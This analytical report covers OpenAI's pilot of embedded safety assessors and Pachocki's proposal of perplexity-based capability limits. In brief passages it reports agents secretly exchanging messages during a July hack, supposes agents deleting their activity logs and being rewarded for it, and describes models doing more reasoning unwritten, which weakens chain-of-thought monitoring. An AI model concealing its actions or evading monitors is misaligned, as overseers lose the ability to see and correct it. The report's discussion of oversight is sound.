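Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, MPR News reports. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the approved list.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees are important to outside researchers because "they tell you what you're missing."

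The July hack is an example of what these limits could hide. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages, but the people who handled the outage in July did not understand what the messages meant. An assessor with only model checkpoints and test results could discover that agents were communicating, but would probably have to interview both teams, or read what they wrote to each other at the time, to learn that one team knew and the other did not.

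A company has legitimate reasons to keep its Slack private. The messages may include personal matters, legal advice and trade secrets unrelated to safety, and staff might write less candidly if they expected outsiders to read them. OpenAI could reduce these problems by opening only the channels where staff discuss training runs, monitoring and incidents. Assessors would still see less than an ordinary employee does, but they could check the official account of a decision against what people said at the time.

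### What the assessors can publish

Even when an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may not be able to publish it. It needs either its own evidence or an attestation, which is a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the information. If OpenAI declines to give one, the terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule protects against publishing gossip or misunderstandings, and an attested statement is harder for OpenAI to disown later. But the rule is least useful for the most damaging information. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning in a meeting, and nobody had written anything down, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm its own failure.

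OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. Transluce has editorial control of its report but must show it to OpenAI before release, and OpenAI can then request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

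"Non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns, since assessors are embedded to see what the public can't. The rule's effect will depend on how often OpenAI makes such requests and how hard an assessor resists them.

An earlier METR project shows how an assessor can make redactions less of a problem. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore learn whether the missing material mattered, even though they can't see it.

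Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter. It applies whether or not a result is favourable or contains a trade secret. If Transluce finds that a deception test works well on a released model but fails on an unreleased one, it can publish only the result for the released model, and readers could overestimate the test. The Apollo terms that Mowshowitz quotes contain no similar ban. METR's work in the spring also suggests that a company doesn't need one, because the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and METR still published a report.

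Disputes between Transluce and OpenAI over access or redaction are handled within OpenAI's own structure. Transluce would first raise a dispute with its contact at the company. The dispute could then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and its members may well side with an assessor against management. But the terms Transluce has published do not include an outside arbitrator.

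### What the Safety and Security Committee receives

The committee will get Transluce's findings unredacted, including those about internal-only models, so OpenAI's managers cannot withhold the results from the people who oversee them, even when they can withhold those results from the public.

According to OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee also oversees model launches together with the full board and can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members at the time included Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

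Delaying a release would not have prevented the July hack, since an internal research model did most of the damage. If Transluce found a serious problem in a similar model, the committee would need to stop a training run or withdraw the model from internal use. According to the 2024 description, the committee oversees the safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, which could cover such a decision. But the only specific power listed there is over releases.

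### One unfavourable finding, from discovery to publication

An example shows the effect of these rules. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that, in one training run, the grading software gave full marks to some agents that had deleted their own activity logs, and the engineer wants to tell Apollo. That run would have taught the model to hide what it does, which would contradict the first claim Apollo is testing.

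If OpenAI has not pre-approved the engineer, Apollo must involve the company before Apollo and the engineer can discuss the matter properly. OpenAI might agree at once, but the engineer would know that their employer was aware of the conversation and might decide to say nothing. The finding would then go unrecorded, and Apollo could not report that the restriction had mattered because it would not know.

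If the engineer does talk, Apollo would look for the training records. If the run is within the agreed scope, Apollo can read the agents' attempts, confirm the deletions and check the scores. It would then have evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer's word. If the run is outside the scope, Apollo would have to ask for access. If access were refused, it could not test the engineer's serious allegation.

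Apollo's remaining option would be to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI gave one, Apollo could publish the information. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain which of its own conclusions were weaker as a result. Readers would then learn that something was missing, but probably not that it concerned deleted logs.

Even if Apollo has the records, OpenAI would get time to fix the problem before publication. That delay makes sense if publishing the flaw would show other people how to evade a monitor, and it might do some good, since OpenAI could retrain the model. But in the meantime, OpenAI would keep making decisions about the model that the public could not judge.

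OpenAI could then ask for redactions. Apollo might write in its draft that agents deleted their logs in 14% of the attempts it sampled, and that the grader gave most of those attempts full marks. OpenAI could argue that the percentage, the design of the grader and the sample logs are confidential, but it could not object to the conclusion merely because it was embarrassing. Apollo might then publish only that it had found evidence that training had rewarded concealment, and that OpenAI had asked it to withhold the details. That would still be an important public finding, but other researchers could not tell whether the problem was rare or common, or check whether Apollo had interpreted the logs correctly.

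If Transluce made the same discovery in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could not publish the finding in any form. The Safety and Security Committee would receive the full finding, including the percentage and the evidence, and any change would depend on OpenAI and the committee.

### Whether OpenAI has a veto

OpenAI can have evidence removed from Apollo's report, but Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI suppress a conclusion because the company dislikes it. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affected the report. Some coverage of the programme said that OpenAI holds a veto over what the assessors publish, which overstates its control over Apollo's conclusions.

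OpenAI has something close to a veto over Transluce's results on internal-only models. It obtained this veto in advance and for the whole category, so it doesn't have to read a finding and reject it. OpenAI also has something like a veto over what employees tell Apollo, unless Apollo can establish the same fact another way.

OpenAI's control over access probably matters more than any of these powers. Redacting a finding leaves a visible gap in a report, and declining an attestation gives Apollo something to disclose. But if an assessor never sees a training run and has no particular reason to ask for it, the report won't show that anything is missing. The argument over Apollo's scope is serious because a narrow scope would leave nobody outside the company's management with a full picture, whereas a wide scope, even with heavy redactions, would give one to the assessors and, in Transluce's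 case, the committee.

### The dispute over employee-level access

Hardly anyone claims that the pilot gives assessors what Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and it has since said that the pilot does not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, EconoTimes reports. Apollo seems to have chosen the word "towards" deliberately in the title of its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*.

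In the NPR article that MPR News republished, Von Arx illustrated the gap by asking readers to imagine an "employee" who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

Mowshowitz himself is less severe. He thinks OpenAI picked four credible partners whose investigations are valuable, and that people should be glad the programme exists. But he insists that it does not meet Altman's commitment, and hopes OpenAI will build on the pilot to get closer to it. Before the pledge, the programme would have looked like a clear advance on testing a finished model shortly before release, but it looks worse now because Altman promised more.

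As part of OpenAI's defence, Ahmad wrote that the company is giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, selected because they matter most for checking "key, relevant and timely safety claims". A small team with a few months could not examine everything an employee can see, so some selection is unavoidable. But OpenAI has the final say in the selection, which weakens its argument. In July, the company did not recognise the importance of what it was looking at, and outsiders are most useful when they can look somewhere the company didn't think to suggest.

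OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and help establish best practices for the industry.

Evaluators have written some rules for the practice, though it is new and companies have not settled on common ones. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A shared format like this could make it easier to compare companies' terms. In September, Apollo proposed principles specifically for embedded evaluations and called them a minimal starting point. OpenAI could have adopted either the standard or Apollo's principles as a baseline and explained any departures.

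The second half of the reply, that access will deepen, is easier to test, because the terms can be compared when Transluce's follow-up comes out, which is due in early 2027. If OpenAI has by then opened its Slack channels on safety, let assessors approach any employee, or dropped the ban on internal-only results, Mowshowitz's hope of a bridge will look justified. The early dispute with Apollo suggests that access won't deepen, though OpenAI and Apollo were still in talks in December.

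OpenAI's position on government regulation makes this more important. Faisal writes that the company has opposed government-led oversight because it says the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that it has offered outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. If those organisations say they cannot see enough to reach a conclusion, OpenAI's argument is much weaker.

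### The three dismissed researchers

Between the September pledges and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers. It reportedly accused them of sharing confidential information with METR, which OpenAI would soon name as one of its assessors. OpenAI said they had violated its procedures for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the dismissals raised questions about independent testing.

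Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, strongly disagrees with OpenAI about the case. He thinks the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies police themselves.

Which view is fairer depends on what the researchers shared and why. METR had already worked on OpenAI's premises in August with access to confidential material. If the three passed on more information of the same kind, about a risk METR was already studying, dismissal would look like a harsh punishment for a procedural breach. If they revealed trade secrets unrelated to safety, most companies would have dismissed them too. It would also matter whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches that did not involve an evaluator.

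Either way, other employees probably noticed the dismissals. An embedded assessor depends on staff who are willing to describe problems, and the dismissals gave them a reason to be cautious. The list of approved employees may help a little, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk, but it doesn't help an engineer who has seen something alarming and isn't on the list.

Such an engineer does have other options. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation against staff who raise issues, and the company has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. Its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. The policy also recognises a right to make disclosures to government agencies and names the California Attorney General's Office as one of them.

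That right does not extend to METR and the other assessors, because they are not government agencies. An employee worried about a training run therefore has clearer protection under the policy when talking to Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, than when talking to an evaluator OpenAI has invited in. OpenAI could fix this by extending the same protection to safety concerns that staff raise with embedded assessors, who are already bound by confidentiality.

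## Perplexity as a measure of how capable a model is

On 22 November, six days after OpenAI named its assessors, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed that AI companies track how quickly AI is advancing by comparing their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and use the results to inform shared safety standards. He also released OpenAI's own scores, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. This gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but he wrote that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that concern.

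Pachocki thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on one source of intelligence, a model trained to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, tracking how well models predict text means tracking the source of their abilities. The scores are for base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet had any reinforcement learning.

### Calculating perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, testers look up the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they take the negative natural logarithm of each of these probabilities and average the results. The average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss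 or pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Suppose the test text is "She poured the hot tea", each word is one token, and the model gave the words these invented probabilities:

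| Word | Probability | Error (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| poured | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| hot | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| tea | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The errors add up to 10.82. Dividing by five gives a log-perplexity of 2.16, and e to the power of 2.16 gives a perplexity of about 8.7. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing each word from 8.7 equally likely options. More than a third of the total error comes from "poured", the word to which the model gave the lowest probability. If a better model gave "poured" a probability of 0.10 and the other words the same probabilities as before, the log-perplexity would fall to 1.84 and the perplexity to 6.3.

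### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main scores with the abilities Pachocki associates with them, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the same numbers. The perplexities and probabilities in this table follow from the log-perplexities:

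| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Usable chains of thought, the basis of later reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
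| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The scores are in nats per token because the logarithm is natural. They are much lower than the score for the sentence about tea because code, which is full of closing brackets, repeated variable names and standard phrases, is more predictable than prose. A score of 0.76 on code therefore can't be used to predict the same model's score on a novel.

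The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token means that the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40% to 47%. Over a thousand tokens, the total error fell from 910 nats to 760, so the newer model would give the whole passage a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher than GPT-4 would. That ratio is so large mainly because a small advantage on each token compounds over a thousand tokens.

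The change is easier to understand as a difference in file size. Pachocki describes a predictor as equivalent to a compressor, because software that predicts a text well only has to store what it failed to predict. A thousand tokens of this code would take up about 1,313 bits with GPT-4 as the predictor and about 1,096 with the newer model, or 16% less.

### Why Pachocki prefers it to benchmarks

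A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. Pachocki's main complaint, KIberblick reports, is that models master new benchmarks so quickly that the scores soon stop distinguishing between them. METR's tests reached a similar limit with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. By contrast, Pachocki says that falling perplexity, a measure OpenAI has used for years, has reliably signalled new abilities.

Benchmarks have other problems. Weights & Biases, which makes AI development tools, notes that models trained on much of the internet have often seen the test questions or close variants, so a higher score may only reflect better memory. Results also depend on what the testers count. On SWE-CoWork, a benchmark published in November that simulates work at a software company, the best coding agents passed almost two thirds of the individual tests but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks.

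Regulators and companies could instead track the computing power used for training. But a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better measure, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a company learned to train the same model with half the computing power, it would look as if it had slowed down, even though the model's perplexity would be unchanged.

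Pachocki's most striking evidence comes from mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the model would be about as uncertain about each token as someone guessing a coin toss. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and thinks there may be nobody testing for them today.

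A falling perplexity score may be a sign that new abilities are coming, but a company would still need other tests to find out which ones, and that is a serious gap in a safety measure. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki matched them up afterwards, and with only a few scores to match, many other things that changed over the same years would fit about as well.

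### The sharp fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines for METR to scores that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

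The recent rate of decline may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter called gw attributes it to OpenAI's recovery from about two years of trouble scaling up pretraining. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the drop is delayed progress, and the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. The new models would be just as capable, but extending the steep line far into 2027 would be a mistake.

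The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes every score less certain, but the differences between models should be more reliable than the scores, since all the models predicted the same code and an unusual file would affect all of them.

Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. There is some evidence against this from models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published on 30 November, measured such models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. Scores on the three kinds of text rose and fell closely together, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. OpenAI's training data may have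 changed differently, so it would help if the company also published its scores on ordinary prose.

### Comparing one company's scores with another's

Each company has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. One might treat "unbelievable" as a single token and another might cut it into three. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so the number of tokens affects the score.

Imagine that two companies test their models on the same file of 4,000 bytes, where a byte is roughly one character of code. Both models make a total error of 800 nats, so they predict the file equally well. Company A's tokeniser cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and Company B's cuts it into 1,250:

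| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 800 nats | 800 nats |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bytes | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Error per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Company B's model is no better, but by the usual measure it seems far ahead and would already be below the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Dividing the error by the number of bytes solves this problem because the file has the same number of bytes whichever tokeniser a company uses.

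Tokenisers can also distort comparisons within one company. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. The new one has about twice as many tokens to choose from, which usually means fewer, longer pieces for the same text. If it produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, a difference equal to about two years of progress at the slower rate. An uncorrected change would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was, but it could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenisers again.

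Counting per byte doesn't make scores comparable if companies use different test texts, because one company's code may be easier to predict than another's. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's scores apply only to its own code and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's or Google's. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also falls over time. Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves, but not their heights.

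Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first, because the change in scores from one of a company's models to its next matters most. That change is enough to show whether the company is speeding up, but not which company is ahead or where to set a single limit for all of them.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

A model that was trained on the test text can recall it instead of predicting it. If a model had memorised 1 token in 20 and gave those tokens a probability of almost 100%, a true score of 0.80 would drop to 0.76, and an ordinary model would look as capable as the one that solved the mathematical problems.

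OpenAI addresses this by testing on private code. Weights & Biases described the practice at the time of GPT-4.5, when the company kept its internal code out of the training data so that it could serve as a clean test. This should prevent most direct leaks, but it is harder to keep out near copies, such as open-source code that OpenAI's programmers pasted into their own files.

Using private text makes the test cleaner but harder for others to repeat. OpenAI is unlikely to give its source code to Google, and if it published the code, other companies' models would soon train on it. Ivanov avoided this problem by using text written after all his models had finished training. Companies could do the same with a new collection every few months, or an outside organisation could keep a secret collection and run the test for everybody. Either way, each new collection would be a little easier or harder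 than the last, so testers would have to run some old models on it to keep the curve consistent.

### What perplexity leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason through problems, and they connect it to tools. Suppose a base model is bad at predicting the product of two ten-digit numbers. If its developer teaches it to use a calculator, it will get the product right, but the base model's perplexity will be the same.

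Perplexity measures only what pretraining contributes to a model. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it has learned.

Perplexity alone would have suggested that OpenAI made no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models scored about the same, although almost three years separated them. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished.

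The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments, the best models' scores on this index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI.

In 2026, by contrast, the perplexity of OpenAI's models began falling much faster, but the Epoch index and another index of general ability showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR research note of 5 December about the discrepancy. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which would allow perplexity and measured ability to diverge. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly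 than its usual reports.

Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, so he says companies should base limits on perplexity together with other measurements. This is reasonable, but the other measurements would probably include benchmarks, and he turned to perplexity because benchmarks have weaknesses.

### How closely prediction tracks ability

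Ivanov's study tests the relationship most directly. It covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrects their perplexity scores for differences between tokenisers. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in Epoch scores.

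The study also found gains that perplexity does not capture. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so ability at a fixed perplexity grew about 52% as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress would therefore have continued even if base models had stopped getting better at prediction.

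These results support using perplexity as one measure among several. But the 90% figure comes from perplexity and release date together, so it doesn't show how well perplexity would do alone. Nineteen models is also a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their weights private.

Kaplan has access to private models and comes to a similar view. He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

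KIberblick cites a January preprint in which researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the better one. The score rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each answer ten one-word questions. The first gets nine right, giving each correct answer a probability of 60%, and gives the correct answer to the question it missed 20%. The second gets only eight right but gives those answers 95%, and gives the correct answers to the two it missed 30% each. The first model has a log-perplexity of 0.62 and the second has 0.28, so the less accurate model scores much better. Such effects may mostly even out over a large body of text, but they could matter when two models' scores are close.

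Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. Some of any text is impossible to predict, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives a file, so even a perfect model would make some errors. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step would remove only 15%. Pachocki acknowledges that small improvements near the minimum could correspond to large jumps in ability. Equal steps on his scale may therefore carry very different risks, and companies can't tell in advance which ones are dangerous.

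A developer could also make a model look weaker than it is. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero. A subtler change would be harder to notice. For example, if a company trained its model to give almost no probability to a type of token that makes up 1% of the test, and each of those tokens added an error of 20, the overall score would rise by about 0.2. That is more than the difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76.

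Even so, perplexity may be a good guide to how much work a model can do without writing out its reasoning, an ability that matters a great deal for safety. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more such work. An agent that can plan several steps without writing them down gives its monitors less to read, so a company could treat falling perplexity as a warning that monitoring chains of thought is becoming less reliable. OpenAI has published figures relating its base models' perplexity to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning, and draganover wants the other leading companies to do the same.

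## An agreement among AI companies to stop at a shared limit

Pachocki wants a common measure of progress so that AI companies can agree on when to stop. In the same post of 22 November, he proposed a limit on how capable their models may become, which companies would pass only after learning to understand and monitor those models better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no company had agreed to a limit by 7 December.

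### How the agreement would work

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the paragraph in which Pachocki sets out his terms. They amount to this sequence:

1. Companies agree on how to test the next generation of models, how to challenge the safety cases for them, and what to disclose. They do this before anyone first uses such a model.
2. They set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements.
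3. They choose a concrete goal for understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.
4. Each company stops when it reaches the limit.
5. When the goal has been met, companies may go further, and they set another limit.

For example, the limit could be a log-perplexity of 0.70, and the goal could be a monitor that catches 95% of staged sabotage attempts by a model that does not write out its reasoning. A company can watch its model's log-perplexity fall during pretraining, and it would end the run at 0.70 even if it had planned another month. It could still use and sell that model, but it could not train a better base model until a monitor reached the 95% goal. Both numbers are illustrations, though 0.70 is where Pachocki's range for transformative abilities begins.

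### What Pachocki left open

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Pachocki also does not say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, so the main penalty might be bad publicity.

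It is also unclear who would check that companies comply. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) found no role for outside checks in either Pachocki's post or an essay on shared safety standards that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November.

The Rundown AI, a newsletter, had pointed out similar gaps in an essay Pachocki wrote in September. The newsletter argued that a workable agreement needs conditions for stopping and restarting, a definition of the activities it covers, rules about evidence, and someone with the authority to decide. The November post outlines how companies would stop and restart but says little about the rest.

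Altman supports the idea. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that he wants the industry to seek agreement on common limits. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he also connected the proposal to the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards. But OpenAI has not promised to stop at any particular score. Davidmanheim writes that when critics raised problems with the measure, three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal. The proposal is therefore best understood as an invitation to negotiate.

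### From "An Alien Mind" to the December interview

The idea goes back at least to 6 September, when Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He also wanted widely mandated standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, a stronger position on enforcement than he took in November.

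The essay also explains why a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring matters so much to Pachocki. OpenAI's main method of checking alignment relies on rewarding a model for its results without rewarding or penalizing its written reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without written reasoning.

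He names defence as one strong argument for training much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to secure the most important ones. Later, people may need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to protect against new dangers such as engineered pathogens.

This argument is hard to reconcile with a limit, which would hold back defenders while attackers outside the agreement kept improving. Pachocki answers that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. A powerful model that nobody can monitor would also be unreliable for defence. During a stop, companies could still use their existing models to find and fix security flaws, but this would help less and less if the attackers' models caught up.

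Pachocki also writes in the essay that progress on alignment has usually come with progress on capabilities. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only when companies built reasoning models. He also doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, at least without help from more powerful AI. Under the later proposal, a low limit could therefore leave companies without the tools they need to meet the goal and restart, while a high one might not stop them before the danger arises.

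By 7 December, when MIT Technology Review published its interview with him, he was saying that companies "must establish a stopping point". Faisal quotes him as saying that he is most concerned about an arms race and that the right approach is "to not train things that we cannot control". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), he believes AI companies genuinely want to slow down, but that a company doing so alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever carries on.

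In September he had promised that OpenAI would hold back its own scaling when necessary, and that month it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company can probably survive a short pause like this, but waiting for a breakthrough in monitoring could take years and is much harder to do alone.

### Why he expects pretraining to speed up

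Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could take off as mathematics did once OpenAI's models became good enough. A model would propose better training methods, the company would use them to train a better model, and that model would find still better methods. According to overfeed.news, he considers an "avalanche" of fundamental advances conceivable as soon as 2027. In the December interview, he said people should take seriously the possibility of breakthroughs within months.

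Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, discussed the proposal alongside two events that had already alarmed many others in the industry: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and a report on how AI was speeding up AI research.

Progress may be slower than the comparison with mathematics suggests. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but researchers have to test a new training method by training models with it, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Companies also have limited computing power for these tests. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki himself says that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet run a research programme.

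Even without an avalanche, companies would have little time to negotiate, because OpenAI could reach 0.70 within months at its 2026 pace. According to Reuters, Pachocki fears that AI-assisted research will improve training faster than it improves monitoring. Companies would then approach the limit sooner while still far from meeting the goal for passing it.

### When two companies would both stop

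AI executives increasingly believe they are in a race that none of them can safely slow alone, according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Whether their companies could slow down together depends on what each company expects to gain by continuing.

Imagine two equally advanced companies, A and B. Each values being ahead at 10, being level at 6 and being behind at 2. If either loses control of its AI, both lose 20. They put the chance of that at 5% if both stop, 30% if only one continues and 40% if both continue. When both stop, for example, each can expect 6 − (0.05 × 20) = 5. The table gives A's payoff and then B's:

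| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, −4 | −2, −2 |

A does better by stopping if B stops (5 rather than 4) and by continuing if B continues (−2 rather than −4). The same is true for B, so both stopping and both continuing are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

A's choice then depends on how likely it thinks B is to stop. At 50%, stopping is worth 0.5 on average and continuing is worth 1, so A continues. With these payoffs, A should stop only if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will stop.

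Verification makes it easier to reach that point. Good inspections would make A more confident that B has stopped. They would also reduce A's loss if B cheated, because A could resume before it fell far behind. If inspections raised A's payoff when B cheats from −4 to −2.5, A would need to be only one-third confident that B has stopped.

Companies that see less danger have a stronger reason to cheat. If all three risks are halved, continuing while B stops is worth 7 to A, and stopping together is worth 5.5. A would then prefer to continue whether or not B stopped. B would reason the same way, so both would continue and each would get 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would continue even if it trusted the other to stop.

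Inspections could still rescue the agreement if B would resume training as soon as A was caught. Getting caught early would then leave A in a race worth 2 instead of a lead worth 7, and A would do better not to cheat if the chance of that was above 30%. So a company doesn't have to share Pachocki's fears to keep the agreement, but the less it shares them, the better the inspections have to be.

### Checking that a company has stopped

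Besides scoring every company's base models on the same secret text, an inspector would need to know that nobody had left a model off the list.

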